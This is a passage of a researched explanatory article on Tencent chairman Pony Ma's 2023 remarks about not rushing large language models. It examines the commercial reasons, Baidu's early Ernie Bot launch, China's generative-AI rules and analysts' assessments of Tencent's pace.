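# Pony Ma on Tencent's Unhurried Approach to Large Language Models

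## What did Pony Ma say about the pace of AI in 2023?

Ma Huateng, known in English as Pony Ma, is chairman and chief executive of Tencent, the Chinese internet company he co-founded in 1998. He earned a computing degree at Shenzhen University in 1993 and then developed paging systems for a telecoms supplier, according to his biography in Tencent's *Interim Report 2023* (2023). Tencent's best-known product is WeChat (Weixin in mainland China), an app for messaging, payments and other services, which had 1,319 million monthly active accounts in March 2023. For the first quarter of that year, Tencent (2023) reported revenue of RMB150 billion (about US$21.8 billion). No large part of the business depended on selling a chatbot. Games brought in RMB48.3 billion and advertising RMB21 billion. Payments, cloud computing and other business services brought in slightly more than games. Most of the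 rest came from a division that sells music subscriptions and virtual items inside games.

Investors nevertheless wanted to hear about chatbots. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to process and produce language. Baidu, the owner of China's leading search engine, demonstrated a rival called Ernie Bot in March 2023, and the e-commerce group Alibaba followed in April with Tongyi Qianwen, or Qwen. In an article on Tencent's results for the financial news site Bamboo Works, Pui pointed out that the company had shown no comparable product by late May. Tencent was working on its own model, Hunyuan, which IMD, a business school, dates to September 2023.

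### How the remarks reached the public

Ma gave his view at Tencent's annual shareholder meeting on Wednesday 17 May 2023, in reply to a question about AI and ChatGPT. Li (2023), in *Pony Ma*, an article for the Chinese business site TMTPost with the fullest English account of the remarks, put the meeting on a Thursday. Deng and Jiang, in *China’s Big Tech bosses take different business approaches towards generative AI*, a report for the South China Morning Post, put it on a Wednesday, and Tencent's stock-exchange filings confirm this. Tencent's *General Mandates to Issue and Repurchase Shares* (2023) called the meeting for 3 p.m. on 17 May at the Grand Hyatt in Hong Kong, and the company published its *Poll Results for the 2023 Annual General Meeting* (2023) the same day. Tencent also released its quarterly results on 17 May, so Ma made both of his statements about AI that week on the same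 day.

The poll results list votes and don't include Ma's remarks. His words come from The Paper, a Chinese digital newspaper, which attributed them to unnamed sources. All the later accounts credit The Paper, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The English accounts are also translations, and they differ. They can be checked against a Chinese summary from 19 May by the Hong Kong news service AAStocks, which the brokerage uSMART republished as *騰訊(00700.HK)馬化騰:集團埋頭研發AI但不急於完成* (roughly, "Tencent is hard at work developing AI but in no hurry to finish"). The summary is a single paragraph, mostly in indirect speech, but it keeps enough of the Chinese phrasing to show where the English versions depart from it.

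### What he told shareholders

Ma started with the size of the opportunity. In Li's version, he said Tencent had at first taken AI for a once-in-a-decade opportunity for the internet industry, but had come to see it as one "that only comes every few hundred years", comparable to electricity in the Industrial Revolution. Deng and Jiang have "once-in-a-century", as does the headline of Li's own article. The Chinese summary supports the longer span, with the phrase 幾百年不遇, "not met with in several hundred years". Translators may have used the familiar English equivalent of a similar stock expression, 百年不遇, which omits "several" and means once in a century. The difference matters little, because in either wording Ma ranked AI above anything that had happened in the lifetime of his own industry.

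Ma took this as a reason not to rush, though another company that believed it had met the chance of several centuries might release whatever it had at once. He said that, seen over a long period, bringing out the light bulb a month earlier was not so important. The translation matters more here, because Li wrote "invent the light bulb", while Deng and Jiang wrote "introducing". The verb in uSMART's text, 拿出來, means to take something out or produce it for others to see, which favours "introducing". On that reading, Ma was talking about when a company releases a product, and he could be relaxed about that while still wanting his engineers to build it as fast as they could.

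The light bulb comparison is loose. A century later, the effect of electric light on everybody matters far more than who sold the first bulb, but a shareholder in a bulb company would have cared a good deal about who was first. A month is also a very short delay, though it roughly fitted the situation on 17 May, when Baidu's demonstration was about two months old and Alibaba's about one. Ma does not say in any of the reported versions how long a delay would have to be to matter.

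Ma next said that Tencent was working hard on AI, like other internet companies, and was not eager to finish early and show off unfinished products. He became known for this sentence, but its wording is among the less certain. Li and Deng and Jiang both give it in indirect speech, with the word "unfinished". Pui puts "half-baked products" in quotation marks and writes "semi-finished" in the summary at the top of the same article. All three could translate 半成品, the ordinary Chinese word for a semi-finished product, but only "half-baked" carries contempt. The Chinese summary has no such phrase, only the statement that Tencent was still thinking some things over and was "not in a hurry to finish early" (不急於早早完成). The lack of hurry is therefore relatively well attested, but the scorn for other people's unfinished work may come partly from a translator.

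Readers at the time could easily have thought of Baidu's Ernie Bot as an example of a half-finished product, because Chinese internet users had mocked it after its March demonstration. Dao Insights' *Tencent chief warns of “huge pain” ahead as AI advances*, published later that summer, judged Tencent's caution shrewd because of that mockery. In the reported remarks, Ma did not name Baidu or any other company.

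Ma said that solid groundwork in the underlying algorithms (the design of the models and the methods for training them), computing power and data mattered more than an early launch. He ranked a fourth item, which English versions call "application scenario" or "use cases", above all three. Both English accounts introduce it with "more importantly", and the Chinese has 更關鍵的, "what is more crucial", followed by 場景落地, business jargon for getting a technology to work in a real setting. This ranking was convenient for Tencent because it already ran a messaging app with 1.3 billion accounts, as well as games, payments and an advertising system, and most competitors lacked those settings.

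Another remark Ma made at the same meeting is consistent with this one, although he was talking about running a company, not about AI. Li reports that he said an excellent company concentrates on its strengths and does not waste energy chasing a share of fields where others are more expert.

Ma's sharpest claim was about other companies' motives. Deng and Jiang quote him as saying, "I think a lot of companies are in too much of a rush", and report that he added that they were trying to raise their share prices, which had never been Tencent's style. Li's wording is softer, with "seemingly" before the part about shares. In the Chinese summary, which is softer still, some companies' hurry to develop AI *may* be meant to lift the stock. Ma offers no evidence in any of these versions. Deng and Jiang contrasted him with Robin Li, the head of Baidu, and Daniel Zhang, then the head of Alibaba, who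 were both pushing products out quickly. Ma plausibly had them in mind, though the contrast was the reporters' own. An unflattering explanation of his rivals' speed was also useful to him, whether or not it was true. He was speaking to shareholders who could see that rivals had something to show and Tencent did not, and he was a large shareholder himself, through a company he wholly owns that held 8.41 per cent of Tencent at the end of June 2023.

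### The results statement of the same day

Ma's statement in Tencent's results release, published on the day of the meeting, shows that he was interested in AI, though his light bulb remark alone might suggest otherwise. The statement is much better evidence of his views than anything from the meeting, because Tencent published it in English under his name. "We are investing in our AI capabilities and cloud infrastructure", he wrote, to take up the opportunities brought by foundation models. Tencent's executives preferred this term in 2023 for large general models on which many different products can be built. Ma expected AI to be a "growth multiplier" that would help the company serve its users and customers better.

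In both statements, foundation models are the groundwork, and growth is supposed to come from existing businesses that use them. Neither mentions a public chatbot. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts much the same that week. According to Li, he said that the company was scaling up the training of its models and that several product teams were already planning features for their own products.

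It is harder to tell how much money backed the promise. Pui reports that Ma pledged to invest "heavily", but that word does not appear in his published statement. Tencent's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, was RMB4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2023, 37 per cent less than a year earlier. In the second quarter it was just under RMB4 billion, up from a year earlier but down from the first quarter. These totals include land and buildings and leave out most of what a company pays its researchers, so they don't measure what Tencent spent on AI. They do suggest that no surge of construction was under way when Ma spoke.

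### Was this a view about AI safety?

As far as the reports go, Ma objected to half-finished AI products because they were half-finished, and he spoke about quality, timing and competitors' motives. His remarks sound a little like the argument that companies should release AI systems more slowly for safety reasons, but they shouldn't be counted as an example of it, because no reported version has him mentioning misuse, accidents or loss of control. An unsafe product can also be called unfinished, however, and a short second-hand account may have left things out.

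Ma did warn of harm elsewhere in 2023, in the preface to Tencent's second yearly report on what it calls sustainable social value. He wrote that the new wave of technology represented by AI could "inflict huge pain" as well as raise human well-being. Dao Insights quoted the preface in an article that is undated but probably from August 2023, since it refers to China's final rules on generative AI as the previous month's news. The first report covered 2021 and came out in May 2022 (Li, 2022), so the second presumably covers 2022.

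Dao Insights abridged the already short passage, using an ellipsis and an inserted "through" to connect the pain to "the process of radical change". If the edit is faithful to the original, Ma was thinking of upheaval, like the suffering of people whose work or way of life was destroyed by industrialisation. This would match the comparison he had used in May, and it is quite different from the fear of a system that escapes human control. He proposed a general remedy, writing that technology had to be "people-centred" and rest on broad consensus and collaboration.

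In the quoted passages, Ma did not connect his warning about the pain AI might cause to Tencent's own timetable, or say that anyone else should hold back a model. Dao Insights placed the preface alongside Tencent's measured pace, the new Chinese rules, and Lau's remark in March that the company would rather do it right than do it in a rush. A reader of that article could easily think Ma had given danger as his reason for waiting.

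## Was the slow pace a commercial choice?

Tencent's Martin Lau made the commercial case for patience two months before Ma talked about light bulbs. When Tencent published its annual results on 22 March 2023, six days after Baidu's demonstration, reporters and analysts wanted to know about chatbots. Nikkei Asia's *Tencent taps AI technology amid first annual revenue drop* quotes Lau as saying it was much more important "to do it right rather than to do it fast". He called a chatbot one of many applications Tencent would launch, an opportunity it could build over time and "not a business threat that we have to tackle immediately". On Tencent's call with analysts, he said the first release would be only one of many iterations.

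Lau also told Nikkei Asia that Tencent's chatbot was at a "very early development stage". In February the Chinese outlet 36Kr had reported on a cross-departmental team for a bot named HunyuanAide, led by Zhang Zhengyou, the head of Tencent's AI laboratory. A person familiar with the matter confirmed the project to Deng, in *Tencent’s ChatGPT rival gets special task force of executives*. But Tencent had nothing ready to release, so it was not really choosing to hold a chatbot back. Lau's argument explains why Tencent's managers could accept being behind Baidu, but it doesn't show that they could have been ahead.

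### Why Baidu had more to fear

Lau distinguished "user-to-user" businesses, which people use to interact with each other, from "user-to-machine" businesses such as search. A search engine returns a page of links, and advertisers pay for places among them. A chatbot gives the answer itself, so the person asking may never see the links or the advertisements. People open WeChat because their friends and colleagues are on it, and a chatbot does not change that. Lau thought Tencent's games were fairly safe too. He told Deng and Qu, for *Tencent eyes its own ChatGPT-style service for super app WeChat*, that it would be hard to create a new game purely from AI-generated content.

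The two companies' positions support his view. Advertising of all kinds brought in about 15 per cent of Tencent's revenue in 2022. Baidu's core business was online marketing, and Fortune (2023) reported that Baidu hoped Ernie Bot would become a second core business and win back users lost to the all-purpose apps of Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Baidu was therefore already losing users to WeChat before ChatGPT appeared, and a competitor's chatbot could draw away more.

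Lau's distinction fits chatbots as they were in early 2023, when they mostly answered questions and wrote text. An assistant that could order dinner or book a train would compete with mini programs, the small apps inside WeChat through which Chinese users made purchases worth several trillion yuan in 2022. Lau named digital assistants and search as possible new growth areas for Tencent. He evidently thought the field was valuable, and his case for patience depended on Tencent still being able to enter it later.

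### The growth multiplier

Lau said, more positively, that AI would be a "growth multiplier", a phrase that reappeared in May in the statement under Ma's name. He meant that a model could help Tencent's existing businesses earn more. It could generate advertisements fitted to each viewer, help developers write mini programs faster, cut the cost of making content, and provide customer service inside WeChat. Cloud customers would also need computing power for their own AI products. None of this requires a public chatbot. Tencent also didn't have to work out how to charge for conversation, since advertisers and cloud customers already paid. The executives said only that the business model for entirely new products would probably evolve over time.

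A year later Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, put a figure on the idea. According to TMTPost's *Tencent Eyes Revenue Boost as Ad to be the First Beneficiary*, he said that a 10 per cent improvement in the click-through rate on advertisements would bring in RMB10 billion of extra revenue, perhaps RMB8 billion of it profit. The sum was hypothetical, but the idea was attractive because Tencent already had the advertising space and the audience.

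But much of this gain came from a different kind of AI. Systems that predict who will click on what are older than ChatGPT, and Tencent had introduced a new one by the end of 2022. Its advertising revenue grew 15 per cent in the last quarter of that year and 17 per cent in the next quarter, before it had released Hunyuan, though new video advertisements and the economic recovery also helped. The multiplier argument is good support for the view that Tencent could profit from AI without a chatbot, but weaker support for waiting, because Tencent did not need to hold back a chatbot to improve its advertisements.

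### Money and chips

Lau was speaking at the end of a bad year. Tencent (2023) reported revenue of RMB554.6 billion for 2022, down 1 per cent and its first annual fall. Zawya attributed the fall to the economic slowdown during the pandemic and a long regulatory crackdown. Profit fell 16 per cent. Tencent cut marketing costs by 28 per cent, to RMB29.2 billion, and capital expenditure by 46 per cent, to RMB18 billion. On 15 December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Ma warned staff that the company could shut any business that underperformed and said that cost-cutting should become a long-term habit. TechNode (2022) reported that he singled out short video as the product key to Tencent's future.

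Tencent recovered quickly, with revenue rising 11 per cent in the first quarter of 2023. TMTPost's *Tencent Sales Return Double-Digit Increase as AI Bets Aim to Boost Growth* identified this as the first double-digit growth since the third quarter of 2021. Adjusted profit, which excludes share-based pay and various one-off items, rose 27 per cent.

Tencent appears to have had the money to move faster. When an analyst asked in March whether large models would push costs up, a Tencent executive, unnamed in the transcript, cited a Microsoft estimate of several hundred million dollars to build one. Half a billion dollars was about RMB3.5 billion, or 0.6 per cent of Tencent's revenue in 2022. The executive said Tencent was "absolutely embarked on" bearing this cost and liked that it was fixed. By contrast, subsidies, on which Chinese internet companies had recently spent heavily, grow with the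 number of users, so the company with the most users pays the most.

On the executive's view, waiting would save Tencent almost nothing, because it would pay for the model anyway. That reasoning assumes that a chatbot is cheap to run once built. In *Don't Bet on Baidu's Chatbot Just Yet* (Lin, 2023), Morningstar analyst Kai Wang disagreed. He expected the extra computing to lower Baidu's gross margins even if its chatbot succeeded. If Wang was right, Tencent could save a good deal by waiting, since it might have to answer questions from more than a billion people.

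The cost cuts may also have contributed to Tencent's slow pace in 2023 by limiting its purchases of servers. In the last quarter of 2022 its operating capital expenditure, which includes servers, was only RMB1.9 billion, 76 per cent less than a year earlier. Its finance chief attributed the fall to tighter control of spending. Tencent had therefore held back on servers before any Chinese company had unveiled a rival to ChatGPT.

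American export rules restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, however much a buyer could pay. Lau said that Tencent had enough chips to create its model and that this was "not a problem", but he gave no number. His claim also covered only creating the model, and a popular chatbot needs chips for every answer it gives. Nikkei Asia described Tencent's chips as a stockpile, which is useful against a temporary shortage, but the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. Delaying chip purchases could therefore do real harm, because a company that waited might later be barred from buying.

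### What Baidu lost and gained by going first

Baidu's Robin Li came close to conceding Ma's later point when he presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. He admitted that the chatbot was "not perfect yet" and said Baidu was launching it anyway "because the market demands it". Taylor (2023) reported in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut* that he relied on slides and recorded demonstrations. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10 per cent and closed 6.4 per cent lower, a loss of about US$3 billion in market value. About 2 million people watched on WeChat, and many wrote "That's it?", according to Silicon UK's *Baidu Shares Rise On Positive Ernie AI Reviews*.

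The fall in the share price lasted a day. Baidu had given some users invitation codes, and they began to post their own tests of Ernie Bot. Liu (2023), in *Baidu Shares Recover As Users Line Up to Test ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot*, reported that the shares closed 13.8 per cent higher on 17 March, about 6 per cent above their level before the presentation. They had also jumped almost 15 per cent in February on news that a chatbot was coming. These gains give some support to Ma's suspicion that other companies were thinking of their share prices, or at least show that they had reason to. But the lift was not dependable, and the shares fell by as much as 4.5 per cent on 27 March, when Baidu replaced a planned public event with a closed meeting.

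Reviewers found Ernie Bot uneven. In tests for Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*, it had a good command of Chinese but made factual errors and avoided political questions. Feng's *ChatGPT vs Ernie Bot* found it better than ChatGPT on recent information because ChatGPT's data stopped in 2021. One popular technology blogger saw a definite gap between it and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, but not an "insanely big" one.

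In return, Baidu got attention and customers. *UPDATE 1-Baidu's Hong Kong shares rebound as users test ChatGPT-like Ernie bot* (Baptista and Xue, 2023) reported that more than 75,000 corporate users applied for a trial within a day. It also quoted the brokerage CITIC Securities, which expected Baidu's first-mover advantage to bring it users and data quickly. Baidu also got practice in running the service. In its *BIDU Q1 2023 Earnings Call*, the company said that the rate at which it could handle queries had risen almost tenfold since March on a normalised basis, which it presented as a gain in efficiency.

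Ordinary users got access much later. Ernie Bot appeared in Apple's Chinese app store during the summer, but Cao noted in *Chinese online search giant Baidu’s Ernie Bot joins iFlytek’s Spark* that only people already approved as testers could use it. The regulator had not yet licensed any such product. Baidu opened it to everyone on 31 August. It received 33 million questions that day, according to Jiang (2023) in *Baidu’s Ernie Bot generative AI service received 33 million questions*, and reached the top of Apple's free chart within 12 hours.

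### When a month matters

For most of 2023, then, Baidu was far ahead of Tencent in publicity but only slightly ahead in users. Ma's claim that a month matters little looks sound when almost nobody can use the rival product. It becomes doubtful once the public is using one, for reasons that Robin Li set out.

Baidu's Robin Li argued that a company cannot innovate behind closed doors. Lancaster University's *Baidu’s Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence* gives his illustration: a blind person can solve a scrambled Rubik's Cube in only two and a half minutes if somebody says after each turn whether it brought the solution closer. When Ernie Bot opened to the public, he told The National (2023) that its users' "massive valuable real-world human feedback" would improve both the model and the product.

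The comparison overstates the value of user feedback. Chatbot users seldom say clearly whether an answer was a step in the right direction, and a developer can pay testers to judge this more carefully. But public use does reveal what people ask for, which is hard to guess in a laboratory. Lau's account also partly supports Robin Li's position, because if building a model is a long process with many iterations, a company that starts the public ones sooner can get through more of them.

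The effect of habit is harder to judge. A person can try a second chatbot in an evening without persuading friends to switch too. Switching is harder for companies that have built a model into their own software, and these were the customers queuing for Baidu's trial in March. The early evidence suggests that consumers were easy to win away. ByteDance released its chatbot Doubao in August 2023, and by May 2024 it had more regular monthly users than Ernie Bot on Apple devices in China, Fortune (2024) reported from Sensor Tower data. Presenting first had not protected Baidu. But Doubao and Ernie Bot reached the general public in the same month, so this is not evidence that a much later entrant would have done as well. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, had been asking staff for a sense of urgency.

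### Does Tencent win by arriving late?

Tencent's existing apps gave it another reason for confidence. Lau said that if the company developed a good chatbot, it could easily add it to WeChat and QQ, its older messaging service, and reach their users immediately. This fits a common view that Tencent enters markets late and wins through distribution.

Tencent built WeChat in a hurry, although it is the favourite example of the benefits of taking one's time. Tencent launched it in 2011 as a messaging service similar to WhatsApp, and by 2019 it had more than a billion monthly users. IMD's *The Panic That Built WeChat’s $700 Billion Super-App* (2026) dates the project to October 2010, when the Canadian start-up Kik had only just launched its own messenger, so Tencent was only months behind. Allen Zhang, who went on to lead WeChat, emailed Ma about Kik's messenger, and Ma replied 马上就做, "do it now".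 Ma recalled at Tsinghua SEM, a business school in Beijing, that three Tencent teams had raced to build the product.

Short video is evidence against the view that Tencent can start late and catch up through WeChat's distribution. By 2018 ByteDance's Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, was one of the market leaders, and Tencent was spending RMB3 billion on subsidies to draw popular creators to its own app, Weishi, as RADII's *Tencent’s Pony Ma and ByteDance’s Zhang Yiming Become Embroiled in Spat* reported. Tencent later built short video into WeChat as Video Accounts, also called Channels, which brought in more than RMB1 billion from advertising in the feed in the last quarter of 2022. But Nikkei Asia put the time each user spent there at about 30 minutes a day in early 2023, only 30 per cent of the figure for Douyin and its rival Kuaishou.

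A chatbot seems closer to short video than to messaging, because people can use it alone. They choose a messenger largely because their friends use it, and Tencent has an enormous advantage in any product chosen for that reason. WeChat could put a chatbot in front of 1.3 billion accounts, but people would go back to it only if its answers were at least as good as the ones they already got elsewhere.

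## Was the slow pace a response to Chinese regulation?

If Tencent had released a chatbot to WeChat's 1.3 billion accounts, it would also have had to answer to the Chinese government for whatever the chatbot wrote. On 11 April 2023, five weeks before Ma spoke to shareholders, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). The CAC and six other government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, in July. Ma's patience may have been partly a response to these rules, although he didn't say so.

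### What a company had to answer for

The heaviest duty in the draft was responsibility for content. Article 5 held a provider responsible "as the producer of the content generated by the product", in the English translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues for Stanford's DigiChina project (*Translation*, 2023). A company could not blame the software or the user who had asked the question. It was responsible even if it only let others build on its model through a programming interface.

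The content had to reflect the "Socialist Core Values", the Communist Party's official list of national virtues. It could not include subversion of state power, incitement to separatism, obscenity, false information or anything that might upset the economic or social order. Such limits are hard to apply to a large language model, because its developers do not write its answers and cannot read them all in advance. Ernie Bot received 33 million questions on its first public day. If one in a million of its answers had broken the rules, Baidu would have been responsible for 33 violations that day. Companies can make a chatbot refuse sensitive subjects, and DW's *China* (2023) described the first public chatbots as subject to "extreme censorship on certain topics". But users can rephrase a question in more ways than a filter's designers can foresee.

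The draft also set rules for training data. The data could not infringe intellectual property, and any personal information in them needed the person's consent or another legal basis. The company also had to ensure that the data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, which nobody could guarantee for data from across the entire internet. According to Li, Lau told analysts in May that this was basically what Tencent was collecting.

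Before opening a service to the public, a company had to submit a security assessment to the regulator, the CAC, and register details of its algorithm. Where no other law set a penalty, the CAC could fine a company that refused to correct a violation up to RMB100,000, about five seconds of Tencent's revenue. The more serious threat was an order to suspend or shut down the service. Tencent wanted the option of putting its chatbot inside WeChat, and it could not know how much of WeChat such an order might affect.

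### What the CAC softened

The final rules were milder. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a commentary for the Chinese law firm Han Kun (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), found "greater tolerance for immature generative AI services" in them. On that reading, the regulator had become more willing to accept unfinished products than Ma said he was.

Generated content no longer had to be true and accurate, but companies had to take effective measures to make it more accurate and to improve their training data. The CAC dropped the ban on content that might upset the economic order, the requirement that users give their real identities, and a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content. Han Kun's marked-up comparison, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the CAC also removed the fine and the power to shut a service down permanently, but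 kept the power to suspend it.

The final text kept the draft's political limits and its rules on responsibility for content. Article 14, in the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), still required companies to stop illegal content promptly. It also required them to report it to the authorities, which the draft had not. Duan and colleagues are therefore only partly right to count the handling of illegal content among the relaxations.

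The security assessment and filing now applied only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A general chatbot inside the country's main messaging app would almost certainly count, so this limit was little help to Tencent. The rules did not formally create a licence for chatbots, but in practice companies waited for clearance. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that a leading app store had already announced on 31 July that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services because they lacked permits under older rules on synthetic content.

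### Why testing in-house was safer

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Tencent could therefore let its programmers and customer-service staff use Hunyuan without a security assessment or a filing. If Hunyuan gave an employee a forbidden answer, Tencent could correct the fault without the public having seen it. Laws on privacy, data and copyright still applied.

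The exemption was less clear when Ma spoke. In Huang and colleagues' translation, the draft covers research, development and use as well as services to the public. The Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as covering development and use only when they serve the public. Under either reading, the draft called for the assessment and filing before a public launch, so a company testing its model in private had much less to fear.

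Once a company opened a service, inspectors could ask where its training data had come from, even if it had begun development in private. A developer planning a public launch therefore had reason to follow the training-data rules from the start.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Lau says that doing a chatbot right matters more than doing it fast |
| 11 April | The CAC publishes the draft rules |
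| 10 May | The period for public comments ends |
| 17 May | Ma tells shareholders that Tencent is in no hurry |
| 23 May | The CAC approves the final text internally |
| 13 July | The CAC publishes the Interim Measures |
| Early August | Tencent announces that it is testing Hunyuan inside the company |
| 15 August | The Interim Measures take effect |
| 30–31 August | The CAC clears the first chatbots, and Baidu and others open theirs to everyone |
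| 7 September | Tencent offers Hunyuan to business customers |
| 15 September | Tencent announces a public launch, subject to approval |
| May 2024 | Tencent launches Yuanbao, its stand-alone chatbot app |

When Ma spoke, the rules were not final, and the public had seen only the strict draft. Comments on it had closed a week earlier, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The official text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), shows that the Cyberspace Administration of China approved the final version at a meeting six days after he spoke. The decree is dated 10 July, three days before publication.

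Reports differ on whether Tencent was among the first companies approved. KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023) listed eight organisations cleared late on 30 August, five from Beijing and three from Shanghai, and Tencent was not among them. Fan's *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (2023) listed the same eight. But Daily Sabah's *China's Baidu, others make ChatGPT-like bots publicly available* cited Chinese media reports of 11 approvals, including one for Tencent, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Tencent is based in Shenzhen, so both counts could be right if the other two additional companies were also based outside Beijing and Shanghai.

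Cao (2023) reported in *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises* that Tencent's public chatbot was still on hold on 7 September. Eight days later, Tencent said it would launch Hunyuan to the public after receiving approval, according to Reuters' *Tencent to launch AI model to public after regulatory approval* (2023). The Reuters report gives no date for the approval and leaves open whether Tencent had already received it. It also gives no date for opening the chatbot to everyone, but the latest plausible date is the launch of Yuanbao in May 2024.

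### Why Tencent might have been warier than others

Tencent had recently learned how much regulators could cost it. S&P Global's *Credit FAQ* (2023) lists the main measures. In 2021 the market regulator blocked Tencent's planned merger of Huya and DouYu, the country's two largest game-streaming companies, the first time China had stopped a merger between two domestic firms. The regulator also ordered Tencent's music business to give up exclusive deals. Other officials limited how long minors could play online games and sometimes approved no new games for months. Tencent's revenue was growing by 20 to 30 per cent at the start of 2020 but shrank slightly in 2022.

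The limits on minors sharply reduced the time they spent playing. Lau said in May 2023 that users under 18 spent 96 per cent less time on Tencent's games than three years earlier, Mobile World Live reported. Official media had once accused the company of supplying "spiritual opium", and Pui linked the criticism to a 77 per cent fall in its shares, from a record HK$775.50 to HK$180.50 in late 2022. Pandemic lockdowns and competition from short video were also hurting the business.

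This history could well have made Tencent hesitate to release a product that might insult the Party in front of a billion people. But the earlier troubles concerned games, music and acquisitions, not AI-generated text, and they were easing by the time Ma spoke. Lau told analysts that the regulatory environment was returning to normal. The following Monday, officials approved 86 new domestic games, including Tencent's fourth of the year.

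### How well does the explanation hold up?

The idea that regulation slowed Tencent down is an inference from the rules and the company's history. Dao Insights mentioned both but did not say that the rules had slowed Tencent. Pui and S&P Global both described Tencent's regulatory troubles in May 2023, when the draft rules were public, but neither connected those troubles to its pace in AI.

Ma's reported remarks don't mention regulation. His silence proves little, because the chairman of a company just emerging from a crackdown had nothing to gain by complaining about the CAC while it was finishing its rules. Lau discussed regulation on 17 May. In TMTPost's paraphrase, he said that the government generally supported AI innovation, and that regulation was necessary and not unique to China. Li adds that Lau pointed to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had told the US Senate that week that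 AI needed rules. Lau's comments are also weak evidence, because he would probably have said much the same even if the draft rules had worried him.

Twenty days before the CAC published its draft, Lau said that Tencent's chatbot was at a very early stage and argued for doing it right rather than fast. Older rules on online services already existed, and Tencent may have expected stricter ones, but the draft itself cannot have caused the earlier delay.

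The timing of Hunyuan's internal tests also suggests that regulation wasn't the only cause of the delay. If Tencent had a finished chatbot in the spring and feared only the rules for public release, it could have tested it widely among its staff. But it didn't announce until the beginning of August that Hunyuan had "now entered the application testing phase within the company", in a statement quoted in CIOTechOutlook's *It is Expanding Testing of 'Hunyuan' AI model+ Says China's Tencent* (2023). TechNode's *Tencent begins AI model beta tests* (2023) noted that this was several months after Baidu and Alibaba had begun testing their models. Tencent may have waited for the exemption published three weeks earlier, or tested quietly before then, but the simpler explanation is that the model wasn't ready.

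Baidu and Alibaba faced the same rules and still showed their chatbots in March and April. Before the Interim Measures, companies could run small public tests, according to Daily Sabah, and Baidu did so by invitation. Tencent could have done the same on a separate website, without touching WeChat. Other Chinese internet companies also had reason to fear regulators; S&P Global describes the stricter antitrust enforcement after 2020 as a problem for such companies generally. Tencent was not avoiding the CAC, either. TechNode's *China's Cyberspace Administration launches register for AI services* (2023) reported that companies affiliated with Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba were all on the register of 41 AI algorithms that the regulator published in June.

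Regulation helps explain why Tencent's delay did it so little harm at first. Alibaba had completed its filings by 31 August but was still waiting for its official launch. Baidu waited five and a half months between its demonstration and its full opening, and Tencent announced its own public launch about two weeks later. The rules held back the leaders while Tencent caught up. They also favoured the kind of product Tencent was preparing, because services for businesses needed no prior approval and, as Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) noted, received less government scrutiny.

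The rules don't explain Tencent's later pace well. Tencent launched Yuanbao eight months after its September announcement, while approvals were becoming routine. The CAC had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, according to TechNode's *China approves 346 generative AI services under national registration scheme* (2025).

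## Was Tencent falling behind, and did it stay behind?

Tencent was behind its rivals in 2023 by the simplest measure, when each first had something to show. Baidu presented its chatbot in March and Alibaba in April, while Tencent showed nothing until September. It is less clear how much those five or six months mattered, or whether the people who called Tencent slow were judging it by anything else.

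### What analysts were measuring

In July 2023, Morningstar analysts Kai Wang, Chelsey Tam, Dan Baker and Ivan Su said Tencent lagged behind Baidu and Alibaba in AI and had given few details of its progress. According to Noordin, in *Baidu and Alibaba spearheading China’s AI charge, but chip curbs to hurt*, they expected those two companies to gain most in the near term because their products had reached the market sooner. Both also had enough cloud computing capacity to run large models.

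The Morningstar analysts thought this was because AI had been "less of a focus" at Tencent, a less flattering explanation than Ma's patience. Tencent had been playing down its business of renting out basic computing power because it was losing money. But the analysts didn't expect the early leaders to stay ahead, since Tencent and ByteDance had plenty of money and data and would bring out their own models. Even for the early leaders, they thought AI might add only 7 to 9 per cent to their estimate of Baidu's value and 4 per cent to Alibaba's.

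Tencent had a reputation for trailing in AI partly because it had said so little about it, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent Says AI Model Coming This Year Is Among China’s Best* (2023). When its executives discussed AI after the second-quarter results in August, they said that work on Hunyuan was going very well and that it would be among the best models in China. In the results statement itself, Tencent (2023) said only that it was offering partners a library of models through its cloud and "refining our proprietary foundation model".

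These judgements were about launch dates and publicity. Nobody outside Tencent could compare Hunyuan's quality with Ernie Bot's until September, when companies got access to Hunyuan. Baidu also did not have a large lead in users before the end of August.

### Why brokers still liked the shares

Stockbrokers kept recommending Tencent throughout 2023, which might seem to contradict the view that it was falling behind. UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers* lists a Buy rating on 5 May, with a target price of HK$460 when the shares traded at HK$342.80. UBS still rated Tencent a Buy in November, although the shares had fallen to HK$287 and it had cut its target to HK$419.

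Most of the reasons brokers gave had little to do with large language models. After the third-quarter results, Ronald Keung of Goldman Sachs kept his Buy rating because adjusted operating profit had risen 36 per cent and the operating margin was the highest since early 2017, according to a summary on the trading platform Moomoo. Thomas Chong of Jefferies cited games, a 20 per cent rise in advertising revenue and higher-than-expected profits, also according to Moomoo.

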